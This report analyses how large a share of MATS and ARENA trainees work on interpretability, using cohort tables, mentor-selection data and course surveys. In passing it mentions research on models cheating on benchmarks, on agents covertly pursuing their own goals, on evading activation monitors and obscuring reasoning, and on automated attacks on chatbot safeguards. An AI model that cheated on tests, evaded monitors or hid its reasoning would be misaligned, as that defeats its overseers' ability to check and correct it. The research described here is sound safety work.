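# Interpretability's share of new AI safety researchers: the evidence from MATS and ARENA

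## What MATS and ARENA are, and how to measure a research area's share

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Interpretability, one of its best-known branches, studies a model's internal workings to explain or predict its behaviour. Many people enter the field through short programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and ARENA, a technical bootcamp in London. Whether a disproportionate share of these newcomers go into interpretability depends partly on the counts and partly on how one defines "share" and "disproportionate", since different definitions can give opposite answers.

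The question matters because the programmes are large relative to the field they supply with researchers. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) compared their roughly 60 scholars with about 500 technical researchers in the whole field, which made a single cohort (one run of the programme) equal to about 12% of the field. They worried that MATS might "unintentionally steer the composition of the AI safety research field" by supporting too many mentors with one style of research.

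That ratio has probably risen since. MATS says in a job advertisement, *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), that it takes in about 300 people a year and that the choice of mentors is "one of the most consequential decisions we make". The *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and another 500 in non-technical work. MATS now trains people for both, so it is fairer to compare its intake with the total of 1,100, of which 300 is 27%. The comparison is rough because the two figures are about a year apart and some scholars already worked in the field. Others leave, and MATS reports that 75% of the alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security. If the same fraction of 300 stayed, that would still be about 225 people a year, or about a fifth of the 2025 field.

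### Interpretability and its neighbours

If GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, is given the words "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it usually continues with two digits above 32. Anyone can discover this without looking inside the network, by trying a few hundred such sentences. An interpretability researcher wants to know what inside the network makes it happen: which components pick up the 32, which ones raise the odds of every larger number, and how the output changes if the researcher switches one of them off.

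That kind of work is mechanistic interpretability, the part of the area that tries to identify the specific internal features and computations behind a behaviour. Researchers often call it reverse engineering. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a task, and the "greater-than" circuit in GPT-2 is a standard test case. Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, two scholars whose paper MATS lists with the Winter 2023-24 cohort, worked with their co-author Neel Nanda to re-examine that circuit using a new tracing method.

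Interpretability also includes work that doesn't require a full account of a model's computation. For example, in one of the Summer 2025 projects that MATS (2025) published, Andrew Qin and Tim Hua altered a model's internal activity to make the model behave during a test as it does in ordinary use.

The same list has examples of most of the alternatives. Evaluations test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Srikar Appalaraju's ImpossibleBench measured how often models cheat to get a good score, and found rates of 30 to 80% among leading models of the time. Oversight and control is MATS's category for research on supervising capable models and limiting the harm they could do. Simon Storf and Rich Barton-Cooper, for example, built monitors to detect AI agents covertly pursuing their own goals. Governance research asks how states and companies should manage AI. Brendan Halstead worked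 on forecasting how long the parties to a treaty pausing AI development could trust it to last. Theory deals with the mathematics and philosophy of agents, often without running a model. Back in Winter 2023-24, Evan Ryan Gunter and Yevgeny Liokumovich, with Victoria Krakovna, proved conditions under which an agent that accepts shutdown in one setting will also accept it in a similar one.

These areas overlap, which makes it hard to count the projects in each. In Summer 2025, MATS listed a project by Atticus Wang under interpretability. The project used other language models to find biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training), and nothing in its summary involves looking inside a network. MATS listed Benjamin Sturgeon's project under evaluations, although it used two standard interpretability techniques to try to locate a model's representation of itself. Counting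 by label would therefore give a different total from counting by method for the same cohort.

The labels have since changed. MATS sorts its work into tracks, which are broad research categories. Interpretability had its own track in Summer 2025, but the programme's current home page, *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, lists it under the Empirical track, along with control, oversight, evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and robustness. The number of people in the Empirical track is therefore only a loose upper limit on how many of its scholars do interpretability.

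### The two programmes

MATS began in late 2021, and 631 researchers have taken part. It first stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars; according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, it now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security. The programme runs full time for 10 to 12 weeks, mostly in Berkeley, with a second site in London. Each scholar (MATS now says "fellow") works on a research project and meets a mentor for at least an hour a week. Scholars usually write a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end. Those with a strong project can apply for a 6-to-12-month extension, which about 80% of recent applicants received.

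The basic unit of MATS is the stream, which consists of one or more mentors and the scholars they take on. Applicants first choose tracks, and those who advance choose streams within them. Mentors rank their stream's applicants, and a matching process uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings to determine offers.

MATS has grown quickly, from 63 scholars and some 20 mentors in Winter 2023-24 to 98 scholars and 57 mentors in Summer 2025. For Summer 2026, MATS's *Summer 2026* page announced 120 scholars and 100 mentors, the largest cohort to that point. Applications grew faster than places, so the acceptance rate fell from 15% to between 5 and 6%. Rocket and colleagues report 429 applicants for the 63 places in Winter 2023-24. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an analysis of the programme's application data, counts about 2,200 applicants and about 120 offers for Summer 2026.

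The most recent MATS cohort, its first in autumn, ran for ten weeks and ended on 4 December 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026* page lists seven tracks, two of them new (biosecurity, and founding and field-building), but doesn't give the number of scholars. In a fundraising post about the 2026 programmes, MATS's Ryan Kidd described plans for 120 scholars in each of the winter and summer cohorts. If both went to plan, an annual intake of about 300 would leave roughly 60 for the autumn, though this estimate comes from round numbers and is too rough to use as a headcount.

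ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is shorter and smaller than MATS and usually comes earlier in a career. Its call for applicants lists MATS first among the places its alumni go next. The program lasts four to five weeks, the first of them an optional review of neural network basics, and teaches the engineering skills needed for technical AI safety work. Its ninth run took place in London from 5 October to 6 November 2026. ARENA reports that the eighth run had 26 participants on site. The seventh drew about 370 applications for 30 places. Participants come mainly to learn, so a research area's share of ARENA is above all its share of teaching time.

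Adding MATS and ARENA participants together overcounts newcomers to AI safety, because some people attend both programmes and some already have experience in the field. Eight of the 26 people at ARENA's eighth run had already worked or done research in AI safety. When MATS asked its Winter 2023-24 scholars what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% said independent alignment research with one (they could give more than one answer). A scholar who would have studied interpretability anyway adds to the area's share of the cohort but isn't evidence that MATS steered anyone towards it.

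### One cohort, four shares

A hypothetical programme has 10 mentors, 40 scholars and 400 applicants. Three of the mentors work on interpretability, and 16 of the scholars work with them. Applicants can list as many research areas as they like on the application form. Interpretability is listed by 220 applicants, 90 of whom list it first.

| What one counts | Interpretability | Everyone | Share |
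|---|---|---|---|
| Mentors | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Scholars | 16 | 40 | 40% |
| Applicants who list it among their interests | 220 | 400 | 55% |
| Applicants who list it first | 90 | 400 | 22.5% |

All four figures are correct. More than half of the programme's applicants are interested in interpretability, but fewer than a quarter put it first, so a critic of the programme could cite the first figure and a defender the second.

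Interpretability's share of mentors differs from its share of scholars because mentors take on different numbers of people. In the example, the three interpretability mentors average 5.3 scholars each, and the other seven average 3.4. Numbers also vary between mentors in real cohorts. In Winter 2023-24, MATS couldn't fund all the scholars its mentors wanted, so it allocated places to each mentor, and Rocket and colleagues describe weighing a new mentor's first scholar against an experienced mentor's eighth. When mentors' numbers differ that much, a list of mentors is a poor guide to what the scholars work on.

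The gap between 55% and 22.5% arises because the form let applicants list several interests. Listing an extra one takes little effort, and the resulting shares add up to far more than 100%. Interpretability could therefore be listed by 55% of applicants and still be less popular than evaluations, if 70% listed evaluations. MATS's own counts overlap in the same way. Applicants for Summer 2026 could select several tracks, and *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) points out that a person who selected both Empirical and Theory appears in both counts.

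One could also count projects. This matters more than it used to, because some streams now cover several areas. The Anthropic stream in Autumn 2026 covered control, oversight, model internals, security and model welfare. Its scholars received their projects only in the second week, after mentors had pitched ideas and scholars had tried some out, so the number who would do interpretability was not yet settled on the first day of the programme.

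### Three standards for "disproportionate"

Whether a share is too large depends on what it is compared with. The simplest comparison is with the shares of other areas, and records of mentors, scholars and projects are the right evidence for it. In the invented cohort, interpretability has 40% of the scholars. If the other 24 divide evenly among evaluations, oversight and control, governance, and theory, each of those areas has 15%, and interpretability is well over twice the size of any of them. But if an analyst merges evaluations with oversight and control, the combined area has 30%, and interpretability's lead is much smaller. Because such results depend on how the other areas are grouped, it's worth checking whether a claim holds under a different grouping.

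A different complaint is that more people want to do interpretability than there are places for them. Testing this means comparing applicants with places, and the result depends heavily on which applicants are counted. In the invented cohort, 90 people put interpretability first and compete for its 16 places, or 5.6 per place, while the 310 who put something else first compete for 24 places, or 12.9 per place. On that count, interpretability is easier to enter than the other areas combined. Counting everyone who lists interpretability makes it look crowded, with 13.75 people per place against 10 in the programme as a whole, but this comparison is unfair because people who list several areas raise the count for each one. A fair comparison would need the same figure for every other area. Even a real surplus of applicants would not settle whether they should want something else or the programme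 should find more interpretability mentors.

The hardest standard to apply is what the field needs. Interpretability could be the largest area in every cohort and still be too small if it were the work most likely to prevent a disaster, or be a tenth of the cohort and still be too large if its graduates found no useful work, so headcounts alone can't show whether its share is right. Interviews with employers help somewhat, because employers know which people they look for and fail to find. But they only cover demand from organisations that exist and have money to hire, and an area that nobody funds yet will have no vacancies, however much it matters.

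An area's need for more researchers also changes as people join it. Rocket and colleagues say that the value of adding a mentor to their own portfolio depends on which mentors are already in it, because research agendas can overlap or complement each other. A tenth interpretability mentor might therefore add less than a second theorist, even if interpretability is the more valuable area overall. MATS still treats such trade-offs as matters of judgement. In its 2026 advertisement, it leaves the person it hires to consider whether the programme should support more work on control or on agent foundations (the mathematical theory of what an agent is).

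## Interpretability among MATS mentors and scholars, 2023 to 2026

In Winter 2023-24, 44% of MATS scholars worked on interpretability, more than twice the share of any other area. MATS thought the programme focused too much on interpretability and changed its mix of mentors. A year later the share was 23%. It seems to have fallen a little further in Summer 2025 and then risen in Winter 2026, though the later figures come from lists of posters and are harder to compare. Since Summer 2026, MATS has had no separate interpretability track.

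| Cohort | What the figure counts | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects (mechanistic interpretability only) | about 20% | about 33% | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | Presentations featuring any interpretability | 52% | – | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% | – | – |
| Winter 2023-24 | Scholars, by research area | 44% | 18% | 17% |
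| Summer 2024 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% | 17% | 27% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Accepted mentors, by track | 18% | 21% | 29% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Scholars, by their mentor's track | 23% | 22% | 31% |
| Summer 2025 | Posters, by track | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | Scholars named on those posters | 18% | 19% | 34% |
| Winter 2026 | Posters, by category | 31% | 11% | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | Streams within the Empirical track | 24% | 32% | 38% |

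Up to Summer 2024, the evaluations column also includes demonstrations, which are projects that show a model doing something dangerous.

### Three figures for one winter

The three Winter 2023-24 figures describe the same 63 scholars. Rocket and colleagues report that 52% of the presentations at the closing symposium featured interpretability and 37% featured mechanistic interpretability. Interpretability talks took up the whole first day of the two-day event. The third figure, 44%, comes from Ryan Kidd, who broke the cohort down by research area in the comments beneath the retrospective.

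The 52% figure is higher than the 37% figure because it also counts non-mechanistic interpretability, which featured in about 15% of presentations. For example, one of the cohort's ten research agendas was concept-based interpretability, which involves looking inside a model for ideas that people would recognise.

The most likely reason the share of presentations (52%) was higher than the share of scholars (44%) is that one presentation could count under several headings, as projects did the summer before, whereas Kidd seems to have put each scholar under one. (The five areas Kidd lists add up to 90%, which leaves room for some smaller ones.) A scholar who used interpretability tools to build a better test for deception could then count towards the 52% but not the 44%. Joint projects would have the opposite effect, because two scholars who give one presentation together count once among presentations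 and twice among scholars.

Of the three figures, the 44% is the best for judging how many newcomers do interpretability, because it is a share of people. The 37% is the closest match for a comparison with Summer 2023, when MATS counted about a fifth of final projects as mechanistic interpretability. The share therefore nearly doubled in half a year, between cohorts of almost the same size (60 and 63 scholars). Sixteen of the winter cohort's 23 mentors were new. The interests of newcomers in general are unlikely to have changed that much in six months, so the change of mentors probably explains much of the increase.

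### One mentor with ten scholars

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, was one of those 23 mentors (4%) but had 10 of the 63 scholars (16%). The other 22 mentors averaged about 2.4 scholars each. Rocket and colleagues also give the number of mentors as 20.

This greatly affects interpretability's share. About 28 of the cohort's 63 scholars (44%) were in interpretability, and Nanda supervised 10 of them, more than a third. Without his stream, interpretability's share would have been 34% (18 of 53). Without an interpretability mentor who had two scholars, it would have been about 43%. A list of mentors alone would not show this difference.

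Nanda's stream also trained 34 people that winter who didn't become scholars and so don't appear among the 63. The stream began with about a month of remote training in mechanistic interpretability for 30 people, ending with a research sprint in pairs. Nanda chose 10 of them as scholars, mainly on their sprint results. Another 14 people audited the training, knowing that they couldn't continue. The other streams had no such training phase, so the cohort figures understate how much of MATS's teaching went to interpretability.

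Nanda has continued to take many scholars. According to the MATS page for Summer 2026, he has taken about 60 so far, roughly a tenth of all participants in the programme.

### The decision to cut interpretability

Rocket and colleagues concluded that mechanistic interpretability was "relatively over-represented" in the Winter 2023-24 cohort. For the next programme, they planned to choose mentors and allocate scholars in a way that reduced its share and increased the shares of evaluations, scalable oversight (ways of supervising models on tasks that are hard for people to check) and control. They didn't say what the right share would be, and they acknowledged that interpretability remained popular with prospective scholars and mentors.

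As a modest first step, MATS aimed to reduce interpretability to 35% of scholars' research in Summer 2024 and to raise oversight and control from 17% to 27%. The cohort was also larger, at about 90 scholars according to MATS. At 35%, some 31 or 32 of them would have worked on interpretability, slightly more than the 28 or so of the previous winter, even though the area's share would have fallen.

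The 35% was a target, and the actual breakdown of scholars may have been different. The mentor list at least shifted in the same direction. One Summer 2024 mentor counted 11 of the 39 mentors as working on mechanistic interpretability (28%), compared with about 8 of 23 the previous winter (35%).

A commenter called Akash, who works in AI policy, thought MATS should go much further. The discussion beneath the retrospective began with a survey of 23 scholars, whose top three choices of organisation for a careers fair were Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Kidd explained that most of the cohort worked on topics, especially interpretability, for which the leading teams were at such companies. Akash replied that the scholars' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process", since MATS had picked the mentors, who then picked scholars who wanted to do their kind of research.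 Akash guessed that this process gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance, and pointed to the ERA fellowship, another training programme, where two thirds of the fellows would work on governance.

Kidd answered that MATS had been trying to find governance mentors since Winter 2022-23. Two had joined that winter, but neither took scholars beyond the training phase. MATS approached seven people for Summer 2023, and one was interested. Another attempt the following winter had little success. MATS then contacted 25 researchers about the next two programmes, and seven expressed interest. By the time of the exchange, it had four governance mentors for Summer 2024. Kidd thought other fellowships were already using most of the available mentors, and that some governance researchers might not want to be associated with MATS's social circle in Berkeley.

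This is a good explanation of why governance was small, but not of why interpretability was so much larger than evaluations or control, which are technical areas where MATS already had mentors. Akash's main point, that MATS influences what its scholars work on, is hard to dispute, since MATS was itself planning to change the mix of research by choosing different mentors. But a programme with fewer interpretability places may not change what newcomers want to work on, and may simply turn away more people who want to do interpretability.

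### Choosing mentors for Winter 2024-25

MATS changed its selection process for the next winter. In *MATS mentor selection*, Daniel Filan and Ryan Kidd describe a "chain of trust": MATS picks advisers, who help pick mentors, who pick scholars, who often pick their own projects. The choice of advisers and mentors therefore settles most of the cohort's research mix before any scholar applies to a stream.

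The 87 people who applied to be mentors hoped to take 223 scholars in total, but MATS expected to have places for only 80.

MATS listed about 100 candidate advisers and invited around 30, of whom 12 were available. Six of the 12 worked on interpretability and six on control or red-teaming, with some overlap because most advisers named several fields. The advisers included Nanda and Lee Sharkey, both interpretability mentors. Advisers had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS ignored any ratings they gave themselves.

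The advisers mostly rated applicants in their own fields, on a scale of 1 to 10. They could also say how confident they were and how many scholars the applicant should have. All but one application had at least three reviewers, and the median was four.

As a rule of thumb, MATS then accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some with averages between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to correct for any biases that remained among the advisers. For neglected areas, MATS paid extra attention to specialists' ratings.

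Finally, MATS decided how many scholars each mentor could take, based on the advisers' ratings and recommendations and, for returning mentors, the opinions of former scholars and MATS staff. Some mentors took fewer scholars than MATS offered, so MATS gave the unused places to other mentors and brought in people from the waiting list. The final cohort had 77 scholars.

Filan and Kidd give the totals for each track. The acceptance rates and averages below follow from them.

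| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Scholars | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| Governance | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

(Agency covers theoretical work on agents and how they cooperate. The applicants by track add up to 86, one fewer than the 87 MATS reports.)

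Interpretability had the most applicants, 28% of the total, and the lowest acceptance rate. MATS accepted half of the applicants from the other four tracks combined (31 of 62). If it had accepted interpretability applicants at the overall rate of 44%, it would have had 10 or 11 interpretability mentors instead of seven.

The interpretability mentors MATS did accept had more scholars each than the mentors in any other track, so interpretability had 18% of the mentors but 23% of the scholars. Even so, the number of interpretability scholars fell from about 28 to 18 in a year, while the whole cohort grew from 63 to 77. The first figure is based on scholars' own research and the second on their mentors' tracks, so the two aren't perfectly comparable, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fall of that size.

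MATS's wish for a diversity of research areas may explain the low acceptance rate. With 24 interpretability applicants to choose from, it had less reason to take one who averaged 6 than a governance researcher with the same score.

But diversity can't be the whole explanation, because oversight and control had the second-largest number of applicants and the highest acceptance rate, well above those of governance and agency. Selecting for diversity alone should have given the smallest tracks the highest rates and oversight and control one of the lowest. The actual rates fit better with the earlier plan to expand oversight, control and evaluations, and MATS says on its page for this cohort that it "deliberately rebalanced" its research away from interpretability and towards those areas.

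The advisers may also have rated interpretability applicants lower, perhaps because the area attracted more people with little mentoring experience or because the advisers thought the field already had enough interpretability research. A shortage of interpretability researchers on the panel is a less likely cause, since the panel had as many of them as it had people working on control or red-teaming. Average ratings by track would help to distinguish a lower opinion of the applicants from a deliberate limit on the area, but Filan and Kidd don't give them.

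The table is also relevant to the exchange with Akash. By this round, 15 people had applied to mentor in governance and MATS accepted six. A shortage of willing mentors was no longer the main obstacle, although MATS may still have had trouble finding mentors its advisers rated highly. Governance had 10% of the scholars, compared with two thirds at ERA.

### From posters to the Empirical track

For Summer 2025, MATS had 115 mentor applicants and took 57 mentors. The best evidence of what their scholars did is MATS's list of posters by track. Interpretability has 11 of the 71 entries under "Research Posters", or 15%, counting each entry once in the track where MATS put it. This count leaves out the separate lists of spotlight talks and remote sessions, which largely repeat the same projects.

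MATS also lists the scholars behind each poster. Of the 88 different people listed, 16 (18%) were interpretability scholars, which is the nearest equivalent to the previous winter's 23%. The cohort had 98 scholars, so about ten are missing from the list. Eight of the 16 worked with Nanda in pairs and produced four posters. As in Winter 2023-24, counting projects instead of people gives too little weight to a stream whose scholars work together.

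Besides Benjamin Sturgeon's, three other projects outside the interpretability track involved studying a model's internals. Jiachen Zhao, under evaluations, found a direction in models' internal activity that makes them disregard a step in their reasoning. Alex Terre, under oversight and control, tested whether models can learn to evade monitors that read that activity. Constanza Fierro, in the same track as Terre, used changes in a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) to detect and steer its behaviour. Counting all four projects as interpretability would bring it to 15 posters, or 21%, still well behind oversight and control.

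The order changed in Winter 2026. MATS (2026) sorted that winter's 54 posters into six categories, and interpretability was the largest, with 17 posters (31%). Oversight and control had 13, and evaluations had six, down from 14 in the summer.

Some of this increase may come from a looser use of the label. MATS opens its description of the Winter 2026 interpretability posters with projects on whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Studying that text doesn't always require looking inside the model. In Summer 2025, MATS had classified similar projects differently. Qiyao Wei's study of how training affects the monitoring of chains of thought was under evaluations, and Wen Xing's work on whether models can obscure their reasoning was under oversight and control. Nanda's description of the stream for Summer 2026 also includes "simpler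 black box methods", which use only a model's inputs and outputs. But oversight and control still had chain-of-thought projects in Winter 2026, so relabelling probably doesn't explain a doubling in interpretability's share of posters. At least some of the reduction MATS made in 2024-25 seems to have been temporary.

Starting with the next cohort, Summer 2026, a breakdown by track no longer shows interpretability's share separately. According to *MATS fellow selection*, applicants for that cohort chose between five tracks: Empirical, Policy & Strategy, Technical Governance, Theory and Compute Infrastructure. Interpretability was part of Empirical, as it was again in Autumn 2026.

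The closest available figure for Summer 2026 comes from research on admissions. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* (2026) grouped 34 Empirical streams by subject to see whether the qualities sought in applicants differed. Eight streams (24%) worked on interpretability, 11 tested for dangerous capabilities, and 13 worked on control and oversight, with one stream counted in both the interpretability and control groups.

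That 24% is a share of Empirical streams only, so interpretability's share of all MATS streams could well be lower. But the analyst left out Nanda, who selects scholars separately. Including Nanda's stream would raise the share to 9 of 35, or 26%, but would still count it the same as a stream with one or two scholars. The "megastream", a group of mentors from Anthropic and other organisations who cover several research areas, also counts as one stream, however many of its scholars choose to do interpretability.

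## What applicants choose, and what ARENA teaches them first

In 2024, MATS applicants were more interested in interpretability than in any other research area. By Summer 2026, slightly more people were applying to streams in evaluations and in oversight and control than to interpretability streams, although interpretability still had the most applicants per stream. Some MATS applicants have taken ARENA's course, which teaches interpretability before any other kind of safety research, so the course may account for part of the interest.

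When Ryan Kidd gave the 35% target for summer 2024, he said that interpretability still had the greatest interest from both applicants and potential mentors. He based this on the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for the Summer 2024 and Winter 2024-25 programmes. The final count for Winter 2024-25 supports his claim about mentors, with interpretability receiving more mentor applications than any other track.

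The next useful figures on applicants are from two years later. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026) counts 2,210 completed applications for Summer 2026, up from 1,184 for Summer 2024.

### Applications in Summer 2026

Applicants for Summer 2026 first chose tracks. According to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, 1,683 of 2,203 (76%) chose Empirical, the track that includes interpretability, and 687 chose Theory, the next most popular. Interest in interpretability can be distinguished from interest in other Empirical work only at the last stage, when the remaining applicants chose individual streams. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups the Empirical streams by subject and counts everyone who applied to at least one stream in each group.

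| Group | Streams | Applicants | Applicants per stream | Applicants on a mentor's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Oversight and control | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 (9.4%) |

(Applicants near the top of a mentor's list get offers, and the rest join a waiting list.)

Interpretability had the fewest applicants of the three groups but the most per stream, almost entirely because of the number of streams. If the same 600 people had applied to every stream in the table, interpretability would still have had 75 applicants per stream and oversight and control only 46. The figures therefore show that roughly equal numbers of people wanted each kind of work, not that applicants prefer interpretability. Those who wanted interpretability had fewer streams to apply to and a lower chance of success.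 Its mentors weren't obviously pickier, since the lists average about 5.1 people per interpretability stream, 5.5 per evaluations stream and 4.5 per control stream.

Many people applied in more than one group, so the three totals add up to 1,930 even though only 804 people reached the last stage. Another part of the same analysis, MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* (2026), gives 1,059 last-stage applicants and doesn't explain the difference. The share who applied to at least one interpretability stream is 75% if 804 is right and 57% if 1,059 is. Both percentages count everyone who applied to an interpretability stream, whether or not it was their first choice. MATS asked applicants to rank their chosen streams, and 40 of the 108 people who accepted offers joined their first choice, but the analysis doesn't break the rankings down by research area.

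The table also leaves out more than half of the applicants, whom MATS had already screened out, mainly using a score for research, technical and soft skills. If interpretability appeals especially to beginners, this screening would have removed many of the people it attracts. The table also omits Nanda's stream, though including it would probably raise interpretability's numbers, and counts one stream under both interpretability and control.

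Another reason for caution is that *MATS fellow selection*, the overview these parts belong to, is unsigned, and MATS doesn't appear to have published a version itself. The overview is dated 10 May 2026 and is on a separate website from MATS's own, but its description of the cohort matches MATS's public one. It is probably best treated as a working paper that is good enough for the broad comparison above, but not for differences of a few percentage points.

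The same analysis suggests what interpretability mentors look for. The analyst modelled how five scores affected an applicant's chance of making a list in each group. With the other scores equal, a maths score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for interpretability, 1.2 for oversight and control, and 0.9 for evaluations. Research skills also mattered most in interpretability, while software engineering and soft skills mattered most in control. The interpretability result rests on 41 successful applicants at most, so the multipliers could easily be wrong. But if the pattern is real, some applicants whom interpretability mentors turn down would be good candidates for control.

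### Nanda's separate route

Applicants to Nanda's stream have to do some interpretability research to be considered. For Winter 2026, he asked them to spend about 12 hours, and no more than 20, on a mechanistic interpretability problem of their choice. They could spend up to two more hours writing a summary of what they had learned. The next phase was online training and a sprint in pairs, as in Winter 2023-24. He planned to admit about 32 people to this five-week phase and give about eight of them a place in Berkeley.

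This process trains people as well as selecting them. Five of Nanda's eight scholars in Summer 2025 had little previous experience with mechanistic interpretability. Of those who got no further than the online phase in that round, five found other MATS mentors, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints. Some unsuccessful applicants have also told him they enjoyed the task so much that they decided to pursue research careers.

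Some of these trainees move into other streams. In Summer 2026, 23 of them also went through MATS's regular admissions, and 13 (57%) made at least one list, compared with 19% of all Empirical applicants at the last stage. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) warns that some of the 13 may owe their place to Nanda's own process. Even so, interpretability training doesn't commit anyone to the area, so counting everyone who has had it would overstate the number who stay.

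### ARENA's course, week by week

Nanda gives his applicants a folder of reference files that includes ARENA's tutorials. ARENA's eighth run, in May and June 2026, had the same five-week timetable as the three before it:

1. **Neural network fundamentals.** Nearly everyone took this optional week.
2. **Transformers and mechanistic interpretability.** Participants build a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) and then reproduce results from well-known interpretability papers.
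3. **Reinforcement learning.** They train models through rewards, including the method that uses human feedback to shape a chatbot's behaviour.
4. **Evaluations.** They work out what could go wrong with a model, design tests for it, and build AI agents to run through those tests.
5. **Capstone project.** They do a short research project of their own, between careers talks and meetings with alumni.

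ARENA teaches interpretability early partly because participants need to know how a transformer works before they can do much else with language models. Much of the interpretability week is therefore general knowledge about transformers, which makes the week a poor measure of how much interpretability ARENA teaches.

Interpretability used to take up more of the course. ARENA's second run, a six-week programme in 2023, had five days of fundamentals, eight of transformers and interpretability, seven of reinforcement learning and four on training large models (Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall, 2023). Leaving out the fundamentals and the capstone, interpretability had 8 of 19 days (42%) in 2023 and 5 of 15 (33%) in 2026. The biggest change came in autumn 2024, when ARENA added the evaluations week because the subject had become crucial to AI safety and had no good teaching material. Until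 then, interpretability was the only kind of safety research with its own large block of the timetable.

ARENA made its largest expansion of material yet in early 2026. McDougall, who founded ARENA, wrote a chapter on alignment science with five sets of exercises, each meant to take one or two days. One set covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in a narrow way makes it behave badly much more widely. ARENA lists the others as the science of misalignment, interpreting reasoning models, the psychology of language models, and investigator agents, which are AI agents that examine other models.

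The interpretability week also gained new material on three techniques:

- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept in a model's internal activity
- activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal activity
- attribution graphs, which map the internal features that led to a particular output

The reinforcement learning week grew too, as did the evaluations week, which added exercises on AI control. But the timetable stayed the same length, and alignment science didn't get its own week, although its five sets would fill at least five days. So ARENA's written course has broadened more than its classroom teaching. According to ARENA, some participants in the eighth run said they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability week's material.

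### Does ARENA create the interest?

O'Rourke and McDougall wrote that mechanistic interpretability had taken up a very large fraction of the ARENA course, and that one reason for its popularity among new researchers was "the abundance of educational material from programs like ARENA". Their account is unusually good evidence because they were criticising their own programme. The material also reached far more people than the course did. By then more than 300 people had joined ARENA's online group, and another training programme, ML4Good, had asked to use parts of the course.

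ARENA taught so much interpretability because it gives quick feedback, needs little prior knowledge or computing power, and has many open problems. These qualities would also appeal to a newcomer who had never heard of ARENA, so it is hard to separate the effect of the teaching from the appeal of the subject.

ARENA's surveys provide a little evidence. Participants in each recent run rated their ability in each subject out of 10 before and after the course, and named their favourite part at the end.

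| Run | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations | Favourite: interpretability | Favourite: evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (spring 2025) | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.9 to 7.5 | 8 of 28 | 3 of 28 |
| Sixth (autumn 2025) | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 8 of 27 | 1 of 27 |
| Seventh (early 2026) | 3.7 to 7.0 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 15 of 29 | 4 of 29 |
| Eighth (summer 2026) | 3.7 to 6.4 | 3.0 to 6.0 | 3.7 to 7.3 | 9 of 26 | 1 of 26 |

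Participants finished every run more confident in evaluations than in interpretability. If people chose the field ARENA made them most confident in, more of them should have gone into evaluations. But over the four runs, 40 of 110 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part, and only nine chose evaluations.

The quality of the teaching explains some of that gap. In the eighth run, participants often found the evaluations exercises less polished than those of earlier weeks. They also thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability. Participants also don't necessarily plan to work on the subject of their favourite week. Reinforcement learning came second with 28 votes, and it is more a general training method than a branch of safety research.

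Demand for more interpretability teaching may be weakening. After the sixth run, some participants told ARENA that the subject deserved two weeks. After the eighth, one participant asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because industry priorities were changing. The most common requests were for lessons on coding with AI agents, lessons on red-teaming and scalable oversight, and more depth on AI control. In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall had promised more on scalable oversight.

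The best test would compare the research areas participants wanted before the course with those they entered afterwards, but ARENA's reports don't include that comparison. Of the 26 people in the eighth run, six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up before they arrived. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the course, and 13 were applying for jobs or planning to. The remaining participant planned to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity. Eighteen said their career goals had changed at least partly, but the report doesn't specify in which direction.

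The one change of direction that the 2023 report gives is towards governance. Greater interest in governance was among the most common changes of plan after that run, which the organisers hadn't expected. So a course that gave more time to interpretability than to anything else could still leave people wanting to do something different.

Capstone projects are the closest thing to a record of what participants work on when they can choose freely, but ARENA's reports on the 2026 runs don't list the projects' topics. O'Rourke and McDougall describe four projects from 2023. Three studied a model's internals, for example by looking for signs of truthfulness in GPT-2's internal activity, and the fourth automated attacks on chatbots' safeguards. O'Rourke and McDougall picked these four as impressive examples, so the proportion that studied internals may not be typical.

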